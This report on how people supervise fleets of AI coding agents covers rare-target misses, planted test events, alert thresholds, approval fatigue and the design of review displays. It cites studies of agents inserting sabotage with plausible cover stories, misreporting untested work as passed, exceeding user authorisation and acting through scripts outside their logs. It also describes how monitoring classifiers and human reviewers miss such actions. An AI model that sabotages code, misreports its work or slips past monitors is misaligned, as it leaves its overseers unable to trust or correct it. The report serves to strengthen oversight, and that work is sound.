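The activation threshold fits a live wall of tiles best, because it explains why people miss rare targets on a display that never ends. Mind wandering probably adds to the misses when hours pass without an anomaly. If this is right, the display needs marks, such as the reserved colour, that are strong enough to draw the attention of someone who expects nothing.

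In batched review, the supervisor opens sessions one at a time and passes or flags each. This is much closer to screening luggage, so misses are more likely to come from requiring too much evidence before flagging a session, or from ending the search too early. A reviewer who has passed 40 normal sessions may skim the next one, or read the crucial command and assume there was a good reason for it.

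### How feedback changes the criterion

In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people presumably learn to expect nothing. Summary feedback after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all six estimates of that effect came from one publication.

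The effect sometimes disappears when people get no feedback. Song and Wolfe found it for road hazards only when they gave feedback, and Lyu and colleagues found the same for abnormal blood cells, with both novices and experts. But withholding feedback does not always prevent the effect. Participants in the mind-wandering and moving-display experiments received no feedback and still missed more of the rare targets.

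People may even shift in the opposite direction, counting more things as targets when targets become rare. In a 2018 study, David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some of the purple ones blue. Similar shifts occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change.

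The line between suspicious and acceptable agent actions is vague, so judging them is more like judging a research proposal than finding a T. After a month without serious anomalies, a supervisor might start flagging agents that read one file more than they needed. Written definitions with fixed examples might keep the supervisor's standard from shifting, although these experiments didn't test that.

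A supervisor of agents is also likely to hear about more of their false alarms than their misses. Suppose the shop's supervisor reviews 1,050 records, each covering one agent's shift, and 50 of them contain a harmful action. A supervisor who flags 90% of the bad records and 10% of the normal ones will catch 45, miss 5 and send 100 for an unnecessary check. Colleagues will report that each of the 100 was harmless, but the supervisor may never hear about the 5. This probably makes people more reluctant to flag records over time. The meta-analysis can't confirm this, because it sorted studies only by when people received feedback, if at all (after each trial or after each block).

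Telling people that they miss many targets can make them more willing to report one. Kunar and colleagues asked 60 people without medical training to search 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block, the researchers falsely told a third of the participants that they were missing about 40% of the cancers and that most people missed 20%. These participants went on to miss fewer cancers than those who received no feedback, but they also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without didn't change. Falsely telling people that they were doing well had no detectable effect.

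An organisation shouldn't give its supervisors false feedback about misses, and such feedback would stop working once they found out it was false. But truthful feedback requires cases where someone already knows the answer.

### Remedies that did not work

Several obvious remedies have done little for rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review the attempts:

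- **Forcing people to wait** before they answered did not eliminate the effect. (Caruso and colleagues cite one experiment in which a delay did reduce the shift in criterion.)
- **Splitting the display** so that people saw half of the items at a time did not reduce it.
- **Showing people the areas they had not looked at**, with the help of an eye tracker, didn't make them search more thoroughly. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports one of these attempts.
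- **Recording people on video** improved detection in general, but the gap between rare and common targets remained.

These results suggest that two easy additions to a log-review tool, disabling the "approve" button for 30 seconds and highlighting the parts of a log that the reviewer has scrolled past, may not help reviewers notice rare anomalies. A reviewer who expects to find nothing could wait out the 30 seconds without paying attention to the log.

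Changing the question worked better. In one experiment, people picked the item that looked most like the target instead of deciding whether a target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. But people then pick something every time, which in an airport would mean searching every bag. The effect came back when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target.

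The first step may still be useful for a fleet of agents, where a wrong choice wastes only the time spent reading a log. Once an hour, the shop's supervisor could choose the most suspicious of the 50 agents and read its recent actions for 3 minutes. This would take 24 minutes of an 8-hour shift and guarantee eight close checks, though they could all be of the same agent. The supervisor could still read the harmful action and dismiss it.

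Motivation helps in some cases. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the targets carried unequal rewards, but prevalence influenced them more than reward did. In Kunar and colleagues' later experiments, signing a pledge to do one's best reduced the prevalence effect when people searched for letters, but not when they searched mammograms. Explaining the medical importance of the task, however, reduced missed cancers. A supervisor should at least know what damage each agent could do.

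### A second reviewer

Having two people check the same material, known as double reading, has produced mixed results. Kunar and colleagues count it among the methods that work, while Becker and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. Both papers cite a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues, the former as evidence for double reading and the latter as evidence against it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* supports the latter interpretation, reporting that working in pairs did not improve detection in that study.

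A second reviewer helps less when both people miss the same anomalies. If their errors are independent and either person's flag triggers a check, two reviewers who each miss 30% of anomalies will together miss only 9%. False alarms also rise, from 10% for each reviewer to 19% for the pair. *Errors in visual search* suggests that misses are almost entirely random when the target is clearly visible, but more consistent when it is hard to see.

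A second reviewer should therefore help most with anomalies that are obvious once someone reads them, such as an agent deleting a database when its task was to fix a typo. It would help less with sabotage that looks like ordinary code, because both reviewers may approve it for the same reason. A second review also doubles the reviewing work, so the shop might reserve it for agents that can change customer records.

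### Planted events

The most promising remedy is to make targets less rare by adding known ones. In the 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues inserted a short burst of trials into a search for rare targets. Half of these trials contained a target, and people were told after each one whether they had been right. Afterwards they found more of the real targets, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that they also raised more false alarms.

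In 2026, Becker and colleagues tested whether spreading such trials out would work as well. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among similar shapes. Each completed 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a target, with and without 50 extra trials. For 52 students, the extra trials came in one burst, and half contained a target. For the other 50 students, every extra trial contained a target, and the software scattered these trials randomly among the ordinary ones. After each extra trial, the display showed the target's location for three seconds.

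Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials by similar amounts. Students also spent longer on displays without a target, averaging 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. The scattered trials raised the overall share of targets from 10% to 25%, and the burst raised it to 17%.

Two later experiments had people search for a T and an O at the same time. In both, 80% of the planted targets were of one kind and 20% were of the other. These are the hit rates on ordinary trials:

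| Experiment and target | Without planted events | With planted events |
|---|---|---|
| 32 people with eye tracking, both targets | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| 81 people, both targets | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| 81 people, target in 80% of planted events | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| 81 people, target in 20% of planted events | 66.9% | 69.9% |

Planted events thus prevented roughly a fifth to a quarter of the misses. The increase in the last row was small enough to be due to chance.

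The half of the 81 people who received no feedback on the planted events also improved. The researchers conclude that planted events work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because a planted target can't change a person's expectations if the person misses it. With feedback, people also improved slightly on the kind of target that appeared in only 20% of planted events.

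False alarms didn't increase in any of these experiments, and the researchers suggest that planted events may improve sensitivity. That improvement is less certain than the rise in hits, because false alarms were too rare to calculate d′ or the criterion in the usual way. The tasks were also easy compared with judging an agent's log.

Some evidence also argues against relying on planted events. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so a team that already has two people read every high-risk session may gain little from planting events.

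### How airports do it

Many airports already plant targets through threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how the system adds stored images of weapons or bombs to the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners see targets more often and get feedback they would almost never get from real threats, and the airport gets a record of each screener's performance. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training.

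Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners at airports with the system detected more threats than those at airports without it, and found the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, though. Performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily tell which images work best or how often the system should show them.

For agents, the software could add an invented session to the review queue, or show an invented action on a tile without running it. The planted events have to be among the items the supervisor reads. If the shop's supervisor reviews 50 whole-shift records a day, about 2.4 of them contain a harmful action. Adding five planted records raises the share with a harmful action from about 5% to 13%. Raising the share of harmful actions among single actions to 10% would require planting nearly 2,700 in every shift.

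The display should show that an event was planted as soon as the supervisor responds to it, before anyone stops a healthy agent or calls a colleague. It should also reveal any planted events the supervisor missed. Supervisors who see fake deletions every day may still assume that a real one is fake, so the first response should be the same for both, such as pressing a button that pauses the agent only if the event is real.

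### Anomalies that nobody has foreseen

Planted events helped only when they resembled the real targets. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 160 people searched for a T and an O, each of which appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. The researchers varied how many of the 50 planted events showed each letter. The benefit was largest for a letter that appeared in all 50 and absent for a letter that appeared in none.

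Eye tracking suggested why. With planted events, people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in those events, but they did not inspect more of the display before giving up. If the shop plants only database deletions, its supervisor will probably get better at spotting deletions but not at noticing an agent that messages another agent without permission.

Training people to look for known targets can leave them poor at seeing anything else. Wolfe describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white lumps. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into one scan, and only four radiologists reported it.

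Broad instructions such as "look for anything suspicious" don't fully solve this. In an experiment reported in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything in certain categories, which were narrower than "anything suspicious". When the category targets were rarer than the specific objects, people missed 37.5% of the category targets but only 5% of the specific objects.

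A varied set of planted events may work better than a narrow one. Becker and colleagues suggest that guns, knives and bombs together might prepare people for weapons in general, but they haven't tested this. Variety also reduces each kind's share of the planted events. An even split across the seven kinds of harm on the shop's list would give each 14%, and the smallest share that helped in Becker's experiments was 20%. The shop could leave out harms that a block already prevents, and change the examples regularly.

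To find kinds of anomalies that nobody has listed, the team still has to read a random sample of sessions, as recommended earlier. It can then add any new kinds it finds to the planted set.

### How long to keep watch

Breaks reduce the vigilance decrement, but there is much less reason to think they reduce the misses caused by rarity. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline in detection. European Union rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image reading, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images.

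It is unclear how well either figure applies to people supervising agents. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that the decrement may not occur in clinical mammography, where readers have a strong reason to care about the result. Agent supervisors also break up their watching by answering questions and reading logs, unlike the people who watched Mackworth's clock.

Half an hour is a reasonable starting limit for pure watching, after which the supervisor could swap with a colleague who has been reviewing finished sessions. The newcomer won't know what the agents have been doing, so the list of recent changes on each card has to include enough for them to take over. The team could then check the limit by scattering planted events through each spell. If supervisors catch as many in the last ten minutes as in the first ten, the team can try longer spells.

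## Setting alerts and leading the reviewer to the evidence

An alert can direct a supervisor to an agent they weren't watching, but most alerts about rare events are false. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that sounds accurate raises about a hundred false alerts for every real one. People who get mostly false alerts tend to respond slowly or stop responding. Developers who use coding agents already approve nearly everything the agents ask for. An alert system should therefore send few alerts, put those with the greatest potential harm first, and show enough evidence beside each one to judge it.

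### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the shop buys a detector that flags 95% of harmful actions and 1% of normal ones. In an average shift, it flags about 2.3 of the 2.4 harmful actions, along with 240 of the roughly 24,000 normal ones. The share of alerts that turn out to be real is the positive predictive value, or PPV. For prevalence p, hit rate H and false alarm rate F,

PPV = Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p)) = 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999) = 0.9%

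If each alert takes 3 minutes to check, checking one shift's alerts takes 12 hours. For half of the alerts to be real anomalies, the detector could wrongly flag only about one normal action in 10,500.

Catching more of the harmful actions would hardly change this. A perfect hit rate would add one real alert about every eight shifts and leave the PPV at 1%. The shop could instead raise the detector's threshold, but that costs hits. If the detector's scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, its sensitivity (d′) is about 4.0. At the threshold where half of its alerts are real, it would catch only 54% of harmful actions. (For statistical signals, the choice of control limit involves the same trade-off.)

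Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a detector in daily use. The detector is a language model classifier that checks a coding agent's riskier actions in place of the user. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no, and a second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. The table applies those rates to the shop.

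| Detector | Hits | False alarms | Real alerts a shift | False alerts a shift | PPV | Hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's detector | 95% | 1% | 2.3 | 240 | 0.9% | 12 |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 2.2 | 2,040 | 0.1% | 102 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 2.0 | 96 | 2% | 4.9 |
| Half of alerts real | 95% | 0.0095% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 50% | 0.2 |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but still only 2% of the remaining alerts are for dangerous actions. It also lets more dangerous actions through. The miss rate was estimated from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

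That is acceptable in auto mode because most false alarms never reach a person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The software alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The shop could copy this for any action that software can stop before it runs. Somebody still has to read alerts about actions that have already happened, or about a pattern over several hours.

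### What false alarms and misses do to people

In 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways in which people depend on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on as normal when it doesn't. In theory, compliance should depend on the PPV, and reliance on the share of unflagged items that are normal. For the shop's detector, that share is 99.9995%. A supervisor would be right almost every time they ignored an unflagged action, but also 99% of the time they ignored an alert.

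Research suggests that people quickly notice when most alarms are false. They then tend to respond more slowly, and in some experiments they ignored the alarms completely. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect.

Misses and false alarms harm performance in different ways. Dixon and Wickens (2006) asked people to fly a simulated drone, search for targets and monitor the aircraft's systems with an unreliable alarm. False alarms made people worse at handling system failures, while misses made them worse at their other tasks, presumably because they spent more time checking the gauges themselves. False alarms seem to have the broader effect. In Dixon and Wickens's work, they reduced both compliance (responding when the alarm sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when it is silent), while misses reduced only reliance. Another study, however, found that each type of error affected both.

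An alarm's misses can make people rely on it less only if they find out about them, and a supervisor of agents may never learn of most misses. Supervisors are therefore likely to respond too little to alerts and to trust tiles that show no alert too much.

Some experiments don't fit this account. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants ignored warnings whether or not the system was fairly reliable. It also cites driving-simulator studies in which compliance was similar at different false alarm rates. In one of them, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

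*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that most studies find people use alarm systems less than they should, so the person and the system together distinguish real signals from noise less well than the system alone. Adding a human check to a good detector may therefore not improve the result.

### Showing how likely an alert is to be real

One remedy is to tell the supervisor how likely each alert is to be real. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested this with people who did a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal". A simulated monitoring system told them how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily demanding more of it.

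*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss, 2005) found a similar benefit, especially when people were busy. It suggests that people who know how likely an alarm is to be real may respond to fewer alarms overall, but that more of their responses will go to real ones.

The shop can get grades from its existing detector by setting three thresholds instead of one. The table again assumes the scores follow bell curves.

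| Grade | Real alerts a shift | False alerts a shift | PPV | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.3 | 1.3 | 50% | 8 minutes |
| Medium | 0.65 | 23 | 3% | 70 minutes |
| Low | 0.33 | 216 | 0.2% | 10.8 hours |

The supervisor can check the top two grades in under an hour and a half and find 81% of the harmful actions. Checking the rest would take nearly eleven hours and find another 14%. It would be sensible to use the reserved colour only for the high grade, list the medium grade beside the grid, and leave the low grade to software or check only a sample of it.

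The calculated result for the high grade is optimistic because it depends on the tails of the two bell curves, where real scores are least likely to fit. The team should base the printed likelihoods on how past alerts turned out. It also has to accept that people will mostly ignore the lowest grade. That is safe only if the grade reflects potential harm as well as likelihood, so that a 1% chance of losing the customer database isn't graded lowest.

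### Limits from industrial control rooms

Operators of refineries and power stations have dealt with too many alarms for decades, and their industries have set limits. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, judges an alarm system by the average number of alarms that each operator receives in normal running:

| Average rate | In an 8-hour shift | Judgement |
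|---|---|---|
| More than 1 a minute | More than 480 | Very likely unacceptable |
| 1 every 2 minutes | 240 | Likely too demanding |
| 1 every 5 minutes | 96 | Manageable |
| Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Fewer than 48 | Very likely acceptable |

ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, treats about 150 alarms per operator a day as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. It defines a flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. It also suggests giving high priority to only about 5% of alarms, medium priority to 15% and low priority to 80%.

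The shop's detector would be in the "too demanding" row. With auto mode's error rates, it would be roughly in the "manageable" one. But staying below a limit doesn't make alerts believable. An industrial alarm is supposed to sound only when the operator needs to act. If the shop kept to 48 alerts a shift, at most 5% of them could be real, because the agents take only 2.4 harmful actions a shift on average.

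The limits also assume that an operator can respond fairly quickly, but a supervisor may have to read a log first. The shop should therefore base its limit on the time available. If it can spare two hours a shift and each alert takes 3 minutes, the limit is 40 alerts per shift.

*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites work by Zwaga and Veldkamp on alarms that repeatedly switch on and off. Operators tend to acknowledge these alarms before finding out where they come from, and dangerous conditions can develop in the meantime. On some panels, acknowledged alarms stay lit, so when many are lit, an operator can't easily tell which came last. In the shop, a silenced alert should stay open, with the time it was raised, until the supervisor records what they found.

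### Putting the queue in order

A list of alerts usually shows them in order of time, which suits a log better than a queue. If the supervisor can't check everything, each minute should go where it prevents the most harm. A simple score is the chance that the alert is real, times the harm if it is, divided by the minutes needed to check it. Three alerts might look like this, with harm in arbitrary units:

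| Alert | Raised at | Chance it is real | Harm if real | Minutes to check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats a failing step | 9:02 | 60% | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Agent reports tests it may not have run | 9:10 | 40% | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Agent gains write access to customer records | 9:14 | 5% | 1,000 | 5 | 10 |

Ranking by score exactly reverses the order of arrival. Ranking by likelihood alone would also put the customer records last. "Harm" should include only what the supervisor can still prevent. If an email has already gone out, the alert can wait for the end-of-shift review, unless the agent is about to send more.

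A team needs a scale for harm, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one that the company used to grade real sessions. The scale runs from 0 for a reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, through 7 for deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. A second scale rates how explicitly the user asked for the action. The shop could use both, because a deletion someone explicitly requested is less urgent than one the agent chose itself.

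Alerts with the same cause should appear as one entry. For the file-server failure described earlier, the supervisor needs a single line with a count of 50. The entry should also show the most unusual case in the group, because one agent may have a different fault or be using the confusion to do something else.

Dismissals should expire, for example at the end of the shift or when the agent gets a new task. Grouping makes it tempting to dismiss a whole class of alerts permanently, and the software might offer to do this after several dismissals. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the person may only have been tired.

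The software should record any alerts that a cap keeps out of the queue and let somebody check a random few. The supervisor should also keep reading a random sample of unflagged work. Reading one agent's full shift takes about 80 minutes, at 10 seconds an action. If the detector catches 95% of harmful actions, a supervisor who reads one random agent's record every shift will find a harmful action it missed about once in 417 shifts. If it catches only half, the supervisor will find one about every 42 shifts. Random reading is therefore a slow way to measure a detector, so the shop should choose agents with dangerous permissions more often than the others.

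These recommendations come from arithmetic and from experience in other industries. No published experiment seems to have compared different ways of ordering a queue of agent alerts.

### People approve almost everything

Most coding agents already have a kind of alert, the permission prompt, which makes the agent wait until its user approves or refuses an action. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse. The high approval rate for permission prompts could be reasonable if nearly all of the actions are safe.

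Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

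The testers seem to have been poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, or to have stopped reading the prompts, as well as being too ready to approve. If they refused ordinary prompts about 3% of the time, as users in general do, their sensitivity (d′) was only about 0.8.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught 6 of the 116 that it allowed, so having them check every command as well would have raised the total only to 943.

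Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so developers working on a live system might read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Survey results suggest that developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review approval prompts carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Overall, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the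 others. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

Asking less often may not be enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested rules that people set in advance to allow, forbid or be asked about categories of action. People with these rules saw fewer prompts for actions that went beyond the task, but they approved a larger share of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 when asked. Where a category of action can safely be forbidden, a rule forbidding it is better than a prompt. For private data, such a rule would have blocked every unwanted action and no useful one, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

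### Developers who accepted sabotage despite a warning

In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), the sabotage study mentioned at the start, 94% of developers missed the malicious code. Each developer had spent around five hours on a coding task with one of four leading models. Judging by their comments, they missed the sabotage because they had reviewed little of the code, the agent had given a plausible cover story, and they trusted the agent too much.

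The sabotage succeeded less often when developers had a safety monitor, but 56% of those developers still accepted the malicious code. An alert can therefore fail more than half the time even when the developer sees it.

Each of the three reasons suggests a change to the alert. A developer who has reviewed little needs to see the relevant lines in the alert. A cover story is less convincing if the alert shows what the code does before it shows the agent's explanation. Too much trust is harder to correct with one message, but the alert could list earlier times when this agent's account and its log disagreed. No one has tested these changes against the sabotage in this study.

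### What to show beside an alert

A supervisor who notices an agent may still not know what to do about it. ParallelPilot's users, for example, noticed more without feeling more in control. After an alert, the supervisor has to judge whether the action fits the task and what will happen if it continues. Current prompts give little help with either. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial tools show a raw command on one line. More informative formats, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, appear mainly with file edits.

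A command can reveal little about what it will do. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Of the 290 reports the paper analysed, 31 involved approval prompts that gave users too little information, and 80 involved actions that users had set the software to approve automatically.

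Suppose that an agent correcting a typo tries to delete part of the shop's customer database. The alert should put four things together:

- **The action and its effect.** "Deletes 3,000 customer records. The last backup is from Monday." The exact command can follow underneath.
- **The task, in the supervisor's own words.** "Correct the spelling of 'delivery' on the returns page."
- **Normal cases.** "None of the last 200 typo corrections touched the database."
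- **The full log**, which should open at the action with the steps before and after it.

Showing the request next to the action helps the reviewer see why the action doesn't fit. In a case that Anthropic describes, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Either looks ordinary alone, but a reviewer who sees them side by side can spot the mismatch. The description of the action's effect should include whether anyone can undo it, which Salerno and colleagues also recommend making clearer.

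Showing reviewers normal cases for comparison matters most when an alert is based on a statistic. "Four refusals in the last hour" means little unless the reviewer knows that the usual number is 1.2. Normal cases may also help reviewers judge a single action, but this hasn't been tested. The software has to choose cases from the same kind of task, because comparing a deletion with 200 database migrations would make it look normal even if the agent was doing something else.

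The display should probably show the agent's own explanation last. Auto mode's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because its designers didn't want the agent to talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse. People may react differently, but developers in the sabotage study mentioned a plausible cover story.

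In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the same classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The supervisor can ask whoever gave the instruction, so the alert should quote the instruction and name that person.

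The log may also be incomplete. *AgentSpy* (2026) records what an agent does from outside the agent's process, because helper scripts that the agent starts can take actions missing from its log. If the shop's agent runs a script that deletes files, its log may contain only one harmless-looking line. For agents with dangerous permissions, the link should also lead to a record made by the operating system or database.

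Finally, the supervisor needs more options than "approve" and "reject". Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people refuse either a single action or a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to delete records with one command might try to delete them with another.

### How a summary can leave out the anomaly

Few supervisors will read a full log for every alert, so most will start with a summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much the agent's final report leaves out, using the 5,851 sessions in SWE-chat. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action in a session from the report alone, it scored an F1 of only 0.20.

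A report has to be shorter than the log, so what it omits matters more than its length. If an agent chose which actions to mention at random, it would have a 91% chance of leaving out a single harmful action. Agents don't choose at random, and the study didn't measure whether they mention dangerous actions more or less often than others. But reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not the developer later had to change the agent's code. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether something went wrong from how thin or confident a report is.

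When agents followed their plans, their reports tended to match the log, but the further they departed from the plan, the more their reports resembled the plan instead. For example, if an agent planned to back up a database, edit it and run the tests, but skipped the backup, its report might still read as if it had done all three.

The researchers checked some claims by hand. One report said all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said the agent had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. These examples show what can go wrong but not how often, because the language model that judged the other claims was too lenient, and the researchers drew no conclusions from its error rate.

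One recommendation is to show the agent's report, plan and log together. The display can link each claim about an action to the step in the log where the agent took it, and mark claims about results, such as "the bug is fixed", that no logged step checked. It can also show which planned steps the agent skipped and which steps it took that weren't in the plan.

A summary should always include certain actions, whatever a language model thinks is important. In the same dataset, 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. At that rate, each of the shop's agents would take about 1.5 such actions in a shift. A simple rule could add them all to the summary in one or two lines. (Sending them as separate alerts would be a bad idea, because the fleet would produce 77 a shift.)

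### Tests of better views of the log

Even a carefully designed summary may make people faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In the first, people used the agent's existing display, which lists each step with summaries in between. They found it long and repetitive, and missed small but important errors. When they asked the agent to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In another task, a participant believed that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, according to the log, although the basket held two.

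The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, so a description of sensible steps can keep people from noticing the one that went wrong. But people also felt lost when a summary left out the process.

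In the third study, the researchers tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a good reason not to judge a summary by how much users like it.

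Another approach is to rearrange the log instead of rewriting it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that groups each request with the actions that followed and their results, and links every item to its original place in the log. Fixed rules do the grouping, so no language model can reword a step at this stage. The method helped eight language models find important decisions, and the evidence for them, in most of the paper's tests.

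One test used 100 real sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did. The models had to identify the decision behind the objection from the part of the log that came before it. Even with the new method, the best score was about 0.52 out of 1. The tests measured language models, so the benefit to human reviewers remains uncertain, but a view that preserves the original steps at least lets a person check the model's answer.

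### Friction and rotation

If clear evidence still doesn't make reviewers think, the process can require them to. Mitchell and colleagues propose several kinds of deliberate friction. Reviewers might write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption their approval depends on. For the most serious actions, the software could require a specific check, or offer several alternatives instead of a single proposal.

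These measures differ from disabling the "approve" button for 30 seconds, which reviewers can wait out without reading anything. Some evidence from cancer screening supports asking for a first judgement. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* found that people searching mammograms relied too heavily on a computer's marks. They missed 21% of cancers when they used the marks to confirm their search, compared with 32% when they used them more interactively, and raised no more false alarms. But these figures come from separate experiments, and mammograms are very different from logs.

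This conflicts with graded alerts, because a printed "50% likely" may anchor the reviewer before they have looked. One compromise is to order the queue by likelihood and show the grade, but hide the detector's explanation until the reviewer has recorded an initial judgment. The shop could require a written judgment only for high-grade alerts, which would come two or three times a shift, because reviewers who had to write one for all 240 alerts would soon paste in the same answer each time.

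Unlike friction, which takes time every day, rotation changes who does the reviewing and for how long. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, moving people between kinds of work, and sharing long or high-stakes tasks among several people. They also suggest that supervisors regularly do some of the agents' work without AI, to keep the skill needed to judge it. For example, one of the shop's supervisors might spend a morning on alerts and an afternoon fixing code by hand.

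The person who approves an action should also have nothing to gain from approving it. A developer whose bonus depends on finished tasks has a reason to dismiss an alert that would delay one. A colleague on another project could review the alert instead, but would know less about the task and rely more on the evidence shown beside the alert.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers are tiring by tracking how long reviews take, how often reviewers disagree with the agent, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. If the shop's supervisors approve as many actions as before but spend 20 seconds on each alert instead of 3 minutes, they have probably stopped reading. But this tracking is workplace surveillance, and supervisors who know the software times them may leave alerts open longer. The proposals come from a position paper that draws on research in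 other fields, and its recommendations haven't been tested together on people who supervise agents.

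## Testing whether the display works

To measure a display's hit rate, the share of anomalies that supervisors catch when using it, a team has to plant anomalies and count how many the supervisors find. Surveys and activity figures can't replace this test, because people who miss an anomaly usually don't know they missed it. To tell a display with a 60% hit rate from one with an 80% hit rate, the team needs about 82 planted anomalies per display. But planting many anomalies makes them more common than in normal work, which makes them easier to catch.

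### What the usual measures leave out

Supervisors' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In the main study of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among 303 people working with agents that the researchers had compromised. Most felt confident that they could perceive AI risks, but fewer than one in ten noticed the attack.

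Throughput and the number of alerts handled can rise when supervision gets worse. A supervisor who closes 240 alerts without reading them has handled six times as many as one who investigates 40. Approval rates are just as ambiguous, since people may approve only because they are tired.

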